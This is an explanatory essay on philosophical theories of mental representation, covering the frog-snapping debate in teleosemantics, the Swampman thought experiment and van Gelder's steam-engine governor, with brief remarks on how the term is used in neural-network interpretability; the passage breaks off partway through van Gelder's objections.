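# Mental representation and what makes something a representation

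## What makes something a representation

A mental representation is a state or structure in a mind, brain or other cognitive system that stands for something, usually outside that system, and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Psychologists and neuroscientists posit such states to explain how people and animals fit their behaviour to their surroundings, and researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted much of the vocabulary. Philosophers have mostly asked what justifies calling a state a representation.

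Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, introduces the subject with a pedestrian who sees an approaching cab and gets out of its way, or hails it. One popular explanation of this behavior is that the pedestrian is in a mental state with the approaching cab as its content. A state's content is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. Martínez remarks that this leaves much that is mysterious, because it does not explain how a state inside the pedestrian can be about a cab down the road.

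The modern discussion usually starts with the Austrian philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object". When we judge, we affirm or deny something; when we love, we love something. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality (it has no special connection with intending to act). Brentano added that nothing physical has it, so it distinguishes the mental from everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains why this is controversial. Pains and low moods are mental, but it is unclear whether they are about anything. And anyone who thinks that minds are physical has to accept that some physical things are about other things. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared explaining how this is possible to trying to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour", because the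 explanation has to account for aboutness using only things that don't already have meaning.

### Vehicles, contents and two questions

A representation's vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries its content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of one cell or a pattern of activity across thousands of cells. In an artificial neural network, it might be an activation, the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents, so a brain state can represent snow as cold without being cold.

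A representation is easily confused with what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for people who study the inner workings of neural networks, points out that well-known papers in that field use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes a feature is a component of the network, such as a floppy-ear detector, and sometimes it is the ear. Distinguishing them separates two research questions: whether an image classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, and which part of the network does the representing.

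Philosophers also distinguish the status question from the content question. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all. Many cognitive scientists say that activity in the hippocampus represents something, and very few say that the colour of a neuron does. Ideally, an answer to the status question would give a principle behind this difference. The content question is what determines what a state represents, given that it is a representation. For example, why do the "place cells" of the hippocampus represent places and not days of the week? Some theorists, including Nicholas Shea, think we have to answer both questions together. Specialists broadly agree about extreme cases, such as river pebbles, which represent nothing, but they agree much less about the cases in between. Martínez lists vervet monkeys' alarm calls and chemical signalling among bacteria as cases where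 they disagree.

Beliefs and desires belong to whole persons, whereas the states that neuroscientists describe belong to parts of persons, and philosophers call these states subpersonal. The pedestrian believes that a cab is coming, but no patch of the pedestrian's visual cortex believes anything, though a neuroscientist may well say that activity there represents the cab's colour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* points out, one could accept that representations figure in subpersonal perceptual processing and deny that they figure in thought. Paul Churchland took roughly the opposite view. He denied that beliefs exist but did not deny that brains represent. So an argument that some layer of a language model represents grammar does not yet bear on whether the model believes anything.

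The representational theory of mind explains beliefs and other attitudes in terms of inner representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes the theory this way. To believe that Elvis is dead is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation with the content that Elvis is dead, and to fear or regret that he is dead is to stand in a different relation to the same representation. On this theory, thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. The best-known version is Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, from 1975, which holds that the representations are structured like sentences, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. One argument for it is that anybody who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, as we would expect if the two thoughts have the same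 parts in a different order. Its defenders now tend to treat it as one working hypothesis among several, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and many of them allow that the mind also uses images or maps. Daniel Dennett rejected the representational theory's account of belief, holding that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing beliefs to it is a successful way of predicting what it does. Even if Fodor is right that a belief gets its content from an inner sentence, we still need to explain how the inner sentence gets its content.

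### What a theory has to allow for

Martínez collects four constraints that most theorists accept. Each of them is modest, and between them they exclude a surprising number of simple proposals.

Representation is asymmetric. A map of Paris represents Paris, but Paris does not represent the map. This is a problem for the old idea that mental states represent things by resembling them, because resemblance is symmetric. A representation can also resemble things it does not represent. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, so something other than its looks must make it a picture of Judy.

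Representations can be wrong. A person can mistake a white wall under a red lamp for a red wall, and a scrub jay can be wrong about where its food is. Representations that work like commands go wrong in a different way, by directing someone to do something they should not do.

Representations can be about distant things. When neuroscientists say that activity in the visual area V4 represents colour, they mean the colour of an object, such as a cab, and not the activity in an earlier visual area that passed the signal along. People can also think about things distant in time, such as dinosaurs.

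Finally, representations can be about things that do not exist, as in hallucinations or beliefs about tree spirits. This puzzled Brentano, who wondered in 1911 whether thinking of something is properly a relation. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both things exist, but a person can think of a tree spirit even though the spirit does not exist.

Proposals differ on whether a test for representations should check the constraint about error. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for language models that include a test for misrepresentation, on the grounds that representing should explain a system's successes and misrepresenting its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, and so leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria. One can leave error out of the test and still expect that whatever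 passes can err.

### Carrying information

Information is the obvious candidate for a physical ingredient of representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and a thermometer carries information about the temperature, without anyone having to mean anything by it. One state carries information about another, in the sense used here, when the two are statistically dependent, so that learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

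The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's work on communication, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the standard definitions. The uncertainty about a variable X is its entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of exactly one bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. The mutual information between them is the difference:

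I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose that X is whether a fly is present and that a fly is present half the time, so H(X) = 1 bit. Y is whether a detector fires, and the detector is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a fly. The chance of a fly is then 0.9 if the detector fires and 0.1 if it stays silent. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the detector carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a fly is present.

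A detector that is always wrong fires exactly when there is no fly. Anyone who knows this can work out from the detector when a fly is present, so H(X|Y) is zero and the detector carries a full bit, nearly twice as much as the one that is right nine times in ten. Information in this sense measures how well someone with the right key could work out X from Y, whatever that key is, and not whether Y is true. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is, even though the wearer's visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

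Mutual information is also symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so the fly carries 0.53 bits about the detector, just as the detector carries 0.53 bits about the fly. If carrying information were enough for representing, flies would represent the detectors that respond to them, and causes generally would represent their effects.

A state can also carry more information than it represents. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, notes that a thermometer carrying the information that it is 10°C also carries the information that it is between 5°C and 15°C. If I see a tuba, my perceptual state carries the information that a brass instrument is present, even if I have no idea what a brass instrument is. Any correlation in the surroundings adds further information. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a researcher who looks for a neural response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that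 turns red as it ripens. A response to redness will also carry information about ripeness, so the researcher could mistake it for a response to ripeness, and could discover the mistake only by testing apples that may stay green when ripe.

### The disjunction problem

Causation at least runs one way, from the cab to the state of the person who sees it. One could therefore propose that a state R represents whatever causes R. Martínez presents this as a toy theory that nobody has ever endorsed, but it is useful for seeing what goes wrong.

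Let R be the state that dogs normally produce in someone who looks at them. One evening, a distant fox in poor light produces R. We want to say that this person has mistaken a fox for a dog, which requires R to mean *dog*. But since the fox caused R, on the theory R represents foxes in poor light as well as dogs. R then means *dog or fox-in-poor-light*, and it is correct. The same reasoning applies to every supposed mistake, because anything that triggers R wrongly is also a cause of R, so the theory cannot allow for error. Fodor pressed this difficulty in 1984, and it is called the disjunction problem because each such cause adds an "or" to the content. A related difficulty is that R also responds to the intermediate links in the causal chain, such as light and retinal images, just as a fuel gauge responds to the current in its lead wire as well as to the petrol in the tank.

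A natural response is to restrict which causes determine what R represents. A theory could count only the cause that best correlates with R, but the best correlate is something like *dog close by in good light*, which is not what people are thinking when they think of a dog. If weaker correlations also count, R represents foxes again. A theory could instead count only what causes R when conditions are good, but which conditions are good depends on what R is supposed to represent. Ryder observes that recognising a tuba may take good light, while recognising stars takes darkness. The theory therefore has to assume the content it was meant to explain. If a scientist chooses the conditions, the result is a theory of what R represents for the scientist. The best-known replies appeal to the function of R or of the system that uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal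 Theories of Mental Content*, no reply is generally accepted, and the recurring complaint is that they presuppose some of the meaning they are supposed to explain.

### Producers and consumers

It is odd to call tree rings representations, because a forester can read them but nothing in the tree does. Many philosophers conclude that a representation has to be a representation *for* something. In the account Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, a representation has a producer, the mechanism that creates it, and a consumer, the part of the system that uses it to produce behaviour or further processing.

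The always-wrong detector, which fires only when no fly is present, shows why the consumer, the mechanism that uses the signal, might matter. An animal that strikes when the detector fires will starve, while one that strikes when it is silent will never miss a fly. The detector carries one bit in both animals, so whether its silence is a missed fly or a correct report of one seems to depend on how the animal uses the signal.

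The consumer has to be a mechanism whose operation one can describe without mentioning what anything means. A thermometer reading means 10°C to the person who reads it because of that person's own thoughts. If inner states got their content from an inner interpreter in the same way, that interpreter's states would need another interpreter to give them content, and so on without end.

A state also doesn't count as a representation just because some consumer could use the information it carries. Baker and colleagues distinguish between information that is useful for a task, information that is also in a usable format, and information that the system actually uses. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but identifying it takes much further processing. A state might even carry useful information in a usable format without affecting anything the animal does.

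Machine-learning researchers commonly use the word "representation" loosely, and for many purposes they are right to. In the loosest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the word sometimes covers any intermediate activation pattern, whether or not it has a clearly defined role in encoding content. Engineers can then compare layers, or ask how compactly a layer summarises its input, without first settling what makes something a representation. But this usage leaves no room for misrepresentation. If a brain region that responds to faces also responds to an electrical outlet, then in the loose sense it correctly represents *face or outlet*. The response to the outlet is a mistake only if we assume something about what the region's activity is for, such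 as identifying other people.

It is a mistake to draw a strict conclusion from the loose sense of "representation". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that as neural networks improve, their activations come to group inputs in similar ways because the networks are all approximating one underlying reality. Researchers test this by comparing patterns of similarity among activations. Landau and Keren object that however well these patterns match, they cannot determine what any given activation represents, because of the disjunction problem. Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty. They use the word "representation" constantly, but in a survey that Pohl and colleagues cite, they report high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence for one.

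### The main families of accounts

Causal and informational theories base content on what causes a state or correlates with it, and add conditions to pick out the causes that fix content. Teleosemantic theories, the most actively developed group, tie content to the functions that a state or its users have acquired through evolution or learning. Sender–receiver theories instead tie it to stable coordination between a mechanism that sends signals and one that acts on them. Structural theories hold that a set of inner states can represent a set of things when relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Theories of phenomenal intentionality derive content from conscious experience. Deflationary views treat content as a gloss that scientists put on a mechanism to explain what it does for the organism. Some researchers doubt that much of cognition needs representations. For example,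 a fielder could catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at a constant velocity, without computing where it will land.

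## How function could fix what a frog's brain represents

Philosophers debate teleosemantic theories, which tie content to function, mostly through the example of a frog. A frog catches flies by darting out its tongue at them, and it will do the same to a lead pellet that is small enough and moves in the right way. Whether this is a mistake, as it naturally seems, depends on what the state in the frog's brain represents. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the state represents a fly, but right if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, even though it gets no food.

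### Recordings from frogs and toads

The case comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). Earlier researchers had mapped the frog's optic nerve by flashing small spots of light at the eye. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots of light were the wrong stimulus, and that the eye might already pick out patterns that matter to a frog. They recorded from single nerve fibres while the frog faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. They moved small objects with magnets attached across the inner surface, using a larger magnet on the outside.

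Most fibres fell into four groups. Three groups respond respectively to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming. A fibre in the fourth group, the "net convexity detectors", responds when a small dark object, 3° across or less, moves into the fibre's patch of the visual field, and keeps responding if the object stops there. A straight edge has no effect. When the experimenters moved a dark square 8° wide through a patch about 7° wide, the fibre did not respond if an edge led but responded well if a corner led. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response. The fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not at all when they moved the picture with the object fixed to it.

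Nothing in the recordings suggests that a real fly would have produced a different signal from the fly-sized object. The frog's behaviour is just as undiscriminating. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. The recordings can't show how the frog uses the signal, because the frogs were lying motionless throughout.

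The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert connected cells to behaviour in experiments on toads, which Karen Neander later made central to her account of the case. Ewert put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved a dark cardboard shape around it at a steady speed, and counted how often the toad turned towards the shape. Toads often turned towards a strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, but mostly ignored the same strip when it stood on end and moved in the same direction. The strip's size, shade and speed were the same in both cases, so the toads must have been responding to how its shape related to its motion. Some cells in the optic tectum, the midbrain area where the optic nerve ends, fired in a similar pattern. Damage to a neighbouring part of the thalamus abolished the preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a frog with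 a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or its own limbs.

Philosophers usually simplify all this to a single state, R. Small, dark, moving things produce R, and R triggers the snap. Philosophers disagree about what R represents.

### Proper functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Most defenders of teleosemantics explain the difference historically: there are hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise had nothing to do with it. Neander gave a careful version in 1991. An item's proper function is to do whatever items of its type did that

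1. contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives), and
2. caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces items of that type.

A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what other hearts did in the past. Teleosemantic theories use this difference between a thing's function and what it actually does to allow for misrepresentation. Dimen (2025) reports that Daniel Dennett applies the idea to a frog snapping at a pellet. In Dennett's view, the snap is a mistake because of the history of selection that led frogs to snap at things, not because of any fact about the frog's neurophysiology.

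Selection has to be part of the definition. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a counterexample that Wright concedes. A man grips a pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, but conducting electricity is not its function. Wright's analysis also leaves it unclear how anything could malfunction, since the first condition requires X to result in Z.

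### What the signal indicates

In the 1980s Fred Dretske combined function with information. In his sense, R indicates C only if C is the case and the probability of C, given R, is 1, so long as certain background conditions hold. An indicator cannot be wrong, but something with the function of indicating can fail to indicate. Roughly, then, R represents C if and only if

1. selection or learning recruited Rs for indicating C, and
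2. it recruited them for causing some bodily movement.

To apply this to the frog, we ask what R indicated while evolution was recruiting it. If frogs' ancestors sometimes snapped at drifting seeds, then R did not guarantee that food was present, so evolution could not have recruited it to indicate food. *Small, dark, moving thing* is a better candidate for what R indicated, though Jerry Fodor doubted that any natural signal is perfectly reliable throughout its recruitment and makes errors only afterwards.

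Dretske was more worried about a different problem, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's field and so steer them down into oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water. But the magnets could only indicate that by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still did correctly. In the frog, R likewise indicates a small dark thing by indicating a pattern of light on the retina.

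In 1986 Dretske concluded that a state has a determinate content only in a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, because such learning leaves no fixed list of nearby stimuli that the state could represent instead. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list eventually becomes fixed for any actual creature. Taken strictly, the requirement also rules out determinate content for innate perceptual states, presumably including R, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general condition.

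Fodor wanted to do without functions altogether. His theory uses laws about what causes what, and Ryder explains it with a pencil and a carrot that looks like one. Both can make someone think of a pencil. The carrot can do so only because it looks the way pencils look, whereas pencils would go on causing pencil-thoughts even if carrots looked like nothing of the kind. In general, R represents X if

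1. it is a law that Xs cause Rs,
2. any law by which something else, Y, causes Rs holds only because Xs cause Rs, and
3. the law that Xs cause Rs does not depend in turn on Ys causing Rs.

Fodor's 1990 version also requires that Xs have actually caused some Rs. He offered these conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary. A blow to the head might make someone think of a pencil whether or not pencils cause such thoughts, and Fodor can reply that his theory doesn't apply to such a case. Ryder thinks this reply makes the theory much less interesting, since perhaps any of our representations could be caused this way.

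Flies and pellets both cause R by being small, dark and moving. If such things stopped causing R, neither flies nor pellets would cause it, but if all flies turned white, pellets still would. So the law that flies cause R depends on the law that small, dark, moving things do, but not vice versa. But the law about small, dark, moving things seems to depend in the same way on a law about patterns of light on the retina. Fodor replies that indefinitely many such patterns can lead to the same thought (one can learn that there is a tuba in the room by seeing it, or by reading a note in any language one knows), and that a law cannot contain an open-ended list. As Ryder observes, this reply works for beliefs but not for a hardwired visual response. The frog's response seems to be hardwired, so Fodor may have to accept that R represents activity in the frog's own receptors.

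### What the signal is for

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the consumer. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* shows the attraction of this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. On this approach, each call is true in the circumstance in which the monkeys' response would suit their survival. For a signal that describes how things are, as opposed to giving an order, Millikan's conditions come to roughly this. R represents C if

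1. R passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has designed the two to cooperate,
2. R belongs to a set of signals that a single rule maps onto states of the world, with differences between signals matching differences between those states, and
3. the rule pairs R with C, and the consumer can perform its function in the Normal way only if the signals correspond to the world according to that rule.

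"Normal", with a capital, means how consumers of this kind did their job on the past occasions that explain why such consumers still exist. It has nothing to do with what usually happens. The honeybee's dance illustrates the second condition, because longer or differently angled runs send the other bees to different places. In the simplified story, the frog's signals vary only in when and where they occur.

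The frog's visual system is the producer, and the mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue are the consumer. Their function is to get food into the frog. When these mechanisms helped frogs' ancestors survive, there was food where R located it, so R represents frog food at that place and time. The theory doesn't require R to be reliable, only to have coincided with food often enough to keep frogs fed. It also has a good answer to the problem about patterns of light, because frogs get no nourishment from light or retinal images.

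### What the visual system responds to

Neander accepts that functions fix content, but thinks that for perception the relevant functions belong to the producer. For a visual system to respond to something, in her sense, is for that thing to cause it to go into some state. A state R of a sensory system represents C, and not some closer item P in the causal chain, if

1. selection favoured the system for producing Rs in response to Cs, and
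2. if selection also favoured it for producing Rs in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means to responding to C, and not the reverse.

Neander adds a requirement about similarities among representations, but it does not affect the frog. The second condition excludes light, because frogs respond to light from small dark things in order to respond to the things, and not the other way round. The first condition stops the same reasoning from extending to food, even though responding to small dark things is a means to eating. No frog's eye has ever been sensitive to how nutritious something is, or to whether it is a fly, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Neander therefore concludes that the frog represents a *small, dark, moving thing*, or whatever configuration of visible features turns out to drive the response. Ewert's experiments with strips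 suggest that "small, dark and moving" is only a first approximation for toads.

On this account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly. Frogs can still misrepresent, as the brain-damaged frog does when it snaps at its own leg, but they do so less often than most people expected. Several critics have objected to the second condition, and some of them doubt that it is consistent with the theory's basic idea. Others object to the requirement that contents be causes. Todd Ganson, for instance, argues that animals judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it, so Neander cannot explain how vision represents distance. The theory also covers only perception and not, for example, thoughts about tomorrow, which, as Millikan points out, tomorrow does not cause.

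### Is the pellet a mistake?

None of the four theories yields *fly*, although most people would probably give that answer first. Martínez offers a different account in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that comes close to it. In a frog's surroundings, being small, dark, mobile and nutritious go together because the animals with these properties belong to a natural kind, and he proposes that R represents that kind. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, also thinks the earlier accounts fail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as another supporter of *fly*.

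| Content of R | Theories that yield it | Is R wrong about a pellet? | Is R wrong about an edible beetle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | None of the four; Martínez and Artiga defend something close to it | Yes | Yes |
| Frog food | Millikan | Yes | No |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Neander; also Fodor and a strict reading of Dretske, if they can exclude patterns of light | No | No |

Snapping at a pellet is an error whether the frog's brain represents *fly* or *frog food*. Eating a small dark beetle, as in the last column, is an error only if the brain represents *fly*, and it seems odd to call that an error.

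Our sense that something goes wrong when the frog eats a pellet is poor evidence for any row of the table. The tongue mechanisms have the function of feeding the frog, and they fail to do so when it eats a pellet, whatever R represents. Neander can say that the snap failed even though the frog saw the pellet accurately.

### The indeterminacy objection

Fodor used the frog to argue that functions cannot fix content at all. Suppose that where frogs live, all flies are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. Then selection for snapping at flies is also selection for snapping at small, dark, moving things, and the history of selection fits either description of what the mechanism detects. If the content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it in natural terms.

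The objection does not depend on the coincidence. Neander illustrates a more general version with antelopes whose altered haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen. This allowed them to move to higher ground and so reach better pasture, which kept them healthier and helped them have more young. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, it favoured the frog's detector for responding to small dark things, thereby helping the frog catch them, and thereby feeding it.

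Millikan and Neander can each reply that their theory picks out one link in this chain. For Millikan it is what the consumer needs, and for Neander it is what the producer responds to. I think the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry Neander co-wrote, is right that the simple objection does not defeat either theory.

But the two theories rely on different links in the same history, so the history alone cannot show which is right. Each needs a reason for relying on its link rather than the other's.

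It is also unclear that Millikan's rule picks out just one content. A frog's ancestors did not benefit from catching a fly that carried a disease, or a healthy fly with a crow beside it. Neander objected that R should then represent something like *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replied by appealing to R's producer, the visual system. She argued that R could have that content only if the visual system had the function of producing states that map onto such specific conditions, which would require it to be sensitive to signs of infection and crows, and it is not. But the frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritiousness either. If it is enough that small dark things are usually food, it ought to be enough that they are usually uninfected food. Martínez argues that Millikan's theory still leaves the content indeterminate, despite what she says. In *Teleosemantics and the frogs*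 (2024), Millikan complained that an outsized literature on the frog had passed on a simplistic picture of how teleosemantics has to work.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to challenge Millikan's choice of link. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state, B, that red things cause. They enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, B therefore represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. Pietroski points out that kimu would join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the consequence and says that B represents *fewer snorf this way*. She asks how a tortoise could otherwise think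 *chow this way*, since nobody can see nutritiousness.

In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Peter Schulte proposed testing theories of content empirically instead of relying on intuitions. He and Neander both argue that Millikan's contents fit badly with mainstream theories of vision, on which a visual system represents the surface features of things before it represents anything deeper, such as whether they are edible. This seems to be the best argument for Neander's answer. A scientist explaining why a toad turns towards one strip and not the other has to mention shape and motion, and adding that R represents food would not help. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that content has a different role, which is to make behaviour reasonable. For example, avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But it is doubtful that a frog's tongue-strike needs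 a reason in this sense.

Others accept the indeterminacy. Dennett finds it harmless, and Papineau used to hold that the mental states of creatures without beliefs and desires have no determinate content, though he abandoned this view in 2016. Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs. His view would explain why philosophers have failed to agree about what the frog represents. Nicholas Agar instead combines the candidate contents into *small, dark, moving frog food*, which makes the frog's response to the pellet an error again.

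### Swampman

All the theories that rely on selection also face a problem that Donald Davidson raised in 1987 as a possible objection to his own theory, which made content depend on history but not on functions. He imagined particles in a swamp colliding by coincidence and forming an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and talks philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the historical account of functions, nothing in him has a function, so nothing in his brain represents anything. Most people find this very hard to believe.

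One can tell the same story about a frog. A swamp-frog would snap at flies, and if Lettvin and colleagues had recorded from its optic nerve, they would have found the same four groups of fibres. This version is especially awkward for Neander because she supports her account of R by pointing to how scientists explain what frogs and toads can do, and they would explain the swamp-frog's abilities in the same way.

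The most direct response is to accept that Swampman represents nothing and explain why it seems otherwise. Neander points out that everything in nature as intricate as an eye has been a product of selection, so we are used to inferring functions from such structures. The inference fails for Swampman because he is the exception. Millikan compares content to water. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but there could not have been any, and a Swampman with thoughts may likewise be imaginable but impossible. Ryder adds that Swampman clearly lacks some of Davidson's thoughts. For example, he cannot think about Davidson's mother, because he has never had any contact with her.

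This makes the position consistent, but it does not give people who doubt the theory a reason to accept its verdict. The comparison with water shows that such an intuition can be wrong, but we believe that water is H₂O because of independent evidence from chemistry. Consciousness makes the verdict harder to accept. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a representation. Dretske replied that a physical duplicate need not share the original's experiences, whereas Neander and Papineau hold that Swampman could be conscious without representing anything.

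Another response is to let learning supply the function. Swampman will reach for cups and sometimes miss, and his successes will reinforce some of his brain states. Whether this gives those states functions depends on why learning matters. For Dretske, trial-and-error learning is itself a process of selection, so Swampman could begin to represent things once he has learned from a few successes. On the alternative that Ryder attributes to Millikan, learned states get their functions from an evolved mechanism that has the function of producing them. Swampman's learning mechanism did not evolve, so on this view he could practise for years without representing anything. Even Dretske's version comes too late to meet the objection, which is about the moment when Swampman first appears. It does make the verdict easier to live with, because his thoughts would be empty only for a while. (Nicholas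 Shea's theory also counts a state's past contributions to the system's own survival.)

In a third reply, Papineau says that teleosemantics is a claim about what representations are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that if representing something just is having a certain selected function, then nothing could represent without one, so a defender who wants a real reduction must deny that a Swampman with thoughts is even possible. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, asks whether it is a mistake to explain what a system is doing now by its evolutionary past, a related worry that doesn't depend on an imaginary case.

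Bence Nanay defines function without reference to history. On his view, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's states can have functions, and therefore contents, as soon as he exists. This meets the objection, although other philosophers have heavily criticised the account. It is less clear that it helps with the frog, because carrying information about either small, dark, moving things or food would contribute to a frog's fitness.

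## Whether a steam-engine governor represents speed

Philosophers who argue about the frog mostly assume that the state in its brain represents something, but disagree about what. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned that assumption for cognition in general. His example was the centrifugal governor, a device that James Watt borrowed from windmills to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. Van Gelder argued that the governor does this without representing the speed, and that minds may work more like governors than like computers.

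### Two ways to control an engine

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops and slows down when its load grows, unless something adjusts the steam supply. Van Gelder imagines a governor that makes the adjustment by following a procedure. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), reproduces the steps, which are roughly these:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel, the heavy wheel that the engine turns.
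2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it has to change, and calculate how far to move the throttle valve.
4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

This computational governor plainly uses representations. The measurement gives a number that stands for the speed, and the later steps work on that number instead of the flywheel. Van Gelder thinks four features of such a device usually occur together: representation, computation, a repeating sequence of steps, and division into parts with separate tasks.

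Watt's governor has a vertical spindle that turns with the flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine runs faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The engine speed, the arms and the valve all change continuously and at the same time, not in a sequence of steps.

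### How the arms move

Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, l the length of the arm and ω the speed of the flywheel in radians per second. Suppose that the spindle turns exactly as fast as the flywheel, so that the gearing is 1, and that the arm itself weighs nothing. For someone turning with the spindle, a centrifugal force of mω²l sin θ pushes the ball, of mass m, outwards. It acts at a height of l cos θ below the hinge. Gravity pulls the ball down with a force of mg at a distance of l sin θ from the spindle. Multiplying each force by its distance gives the two opposing turning effects. Dividing by ml² and adding friction at the hinge, with strength r, gives the equation of motion:

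d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

If the arms settle at a fixed angle, both derivatives are zero, which leaves

sin θ (ω² cos θ − g/l) = 0

So either the arms hang straight down, or

cos θ = g/(lω²)

*On Uniform Rotation*, a paper on governors in the *Philosophical Transactions*, gives the same relation in another form: the time a ball takes to go round is proportional to √(l cos θ).

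If the arms are 0.2 m long and g = 9.81 m/s², then at 10 rad/s cos θ is 9.81/(0.2 × 100), or 0.49, and the arms settle at about 61°. At 8 rad/s, cos θ is 9.81/(0.2 × 64), or 0.77, and they settle at about 40°. Below about 7 rad/s the formula would require a cosine greater than 1, so the arms hang straight down, whether the engine is turning at 6 rad/s or standing still.

Under a heavier load, the valve must open wider. It does so only when the governor's arms hang lower, which happens only at a lower speed. Watt's governor therefore keeps changes in speed small without eliminating them.

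The arms also take time to settle. Suppose an engine running at 8 rad/s suddenly loses some of its load and jumps to 10. For a moment the arms are still at 40°. If the speed stayed at 10 and there were no friction, they would reach 61° after about a fifth of a second and swing on to about 78°, the resting angle for 15 rad/s. In a working engine the speed would not stay at 10, because the rising arms would already be closing the valve.

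### Van Gelder's objections and Bechtel's replies

Van Gelder takes a representation to be a state that stands in for something else, under some general scheme, and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards that thing. He considers it attractive but misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The idea is attractive because the angle depends on the speed and controls the valve.

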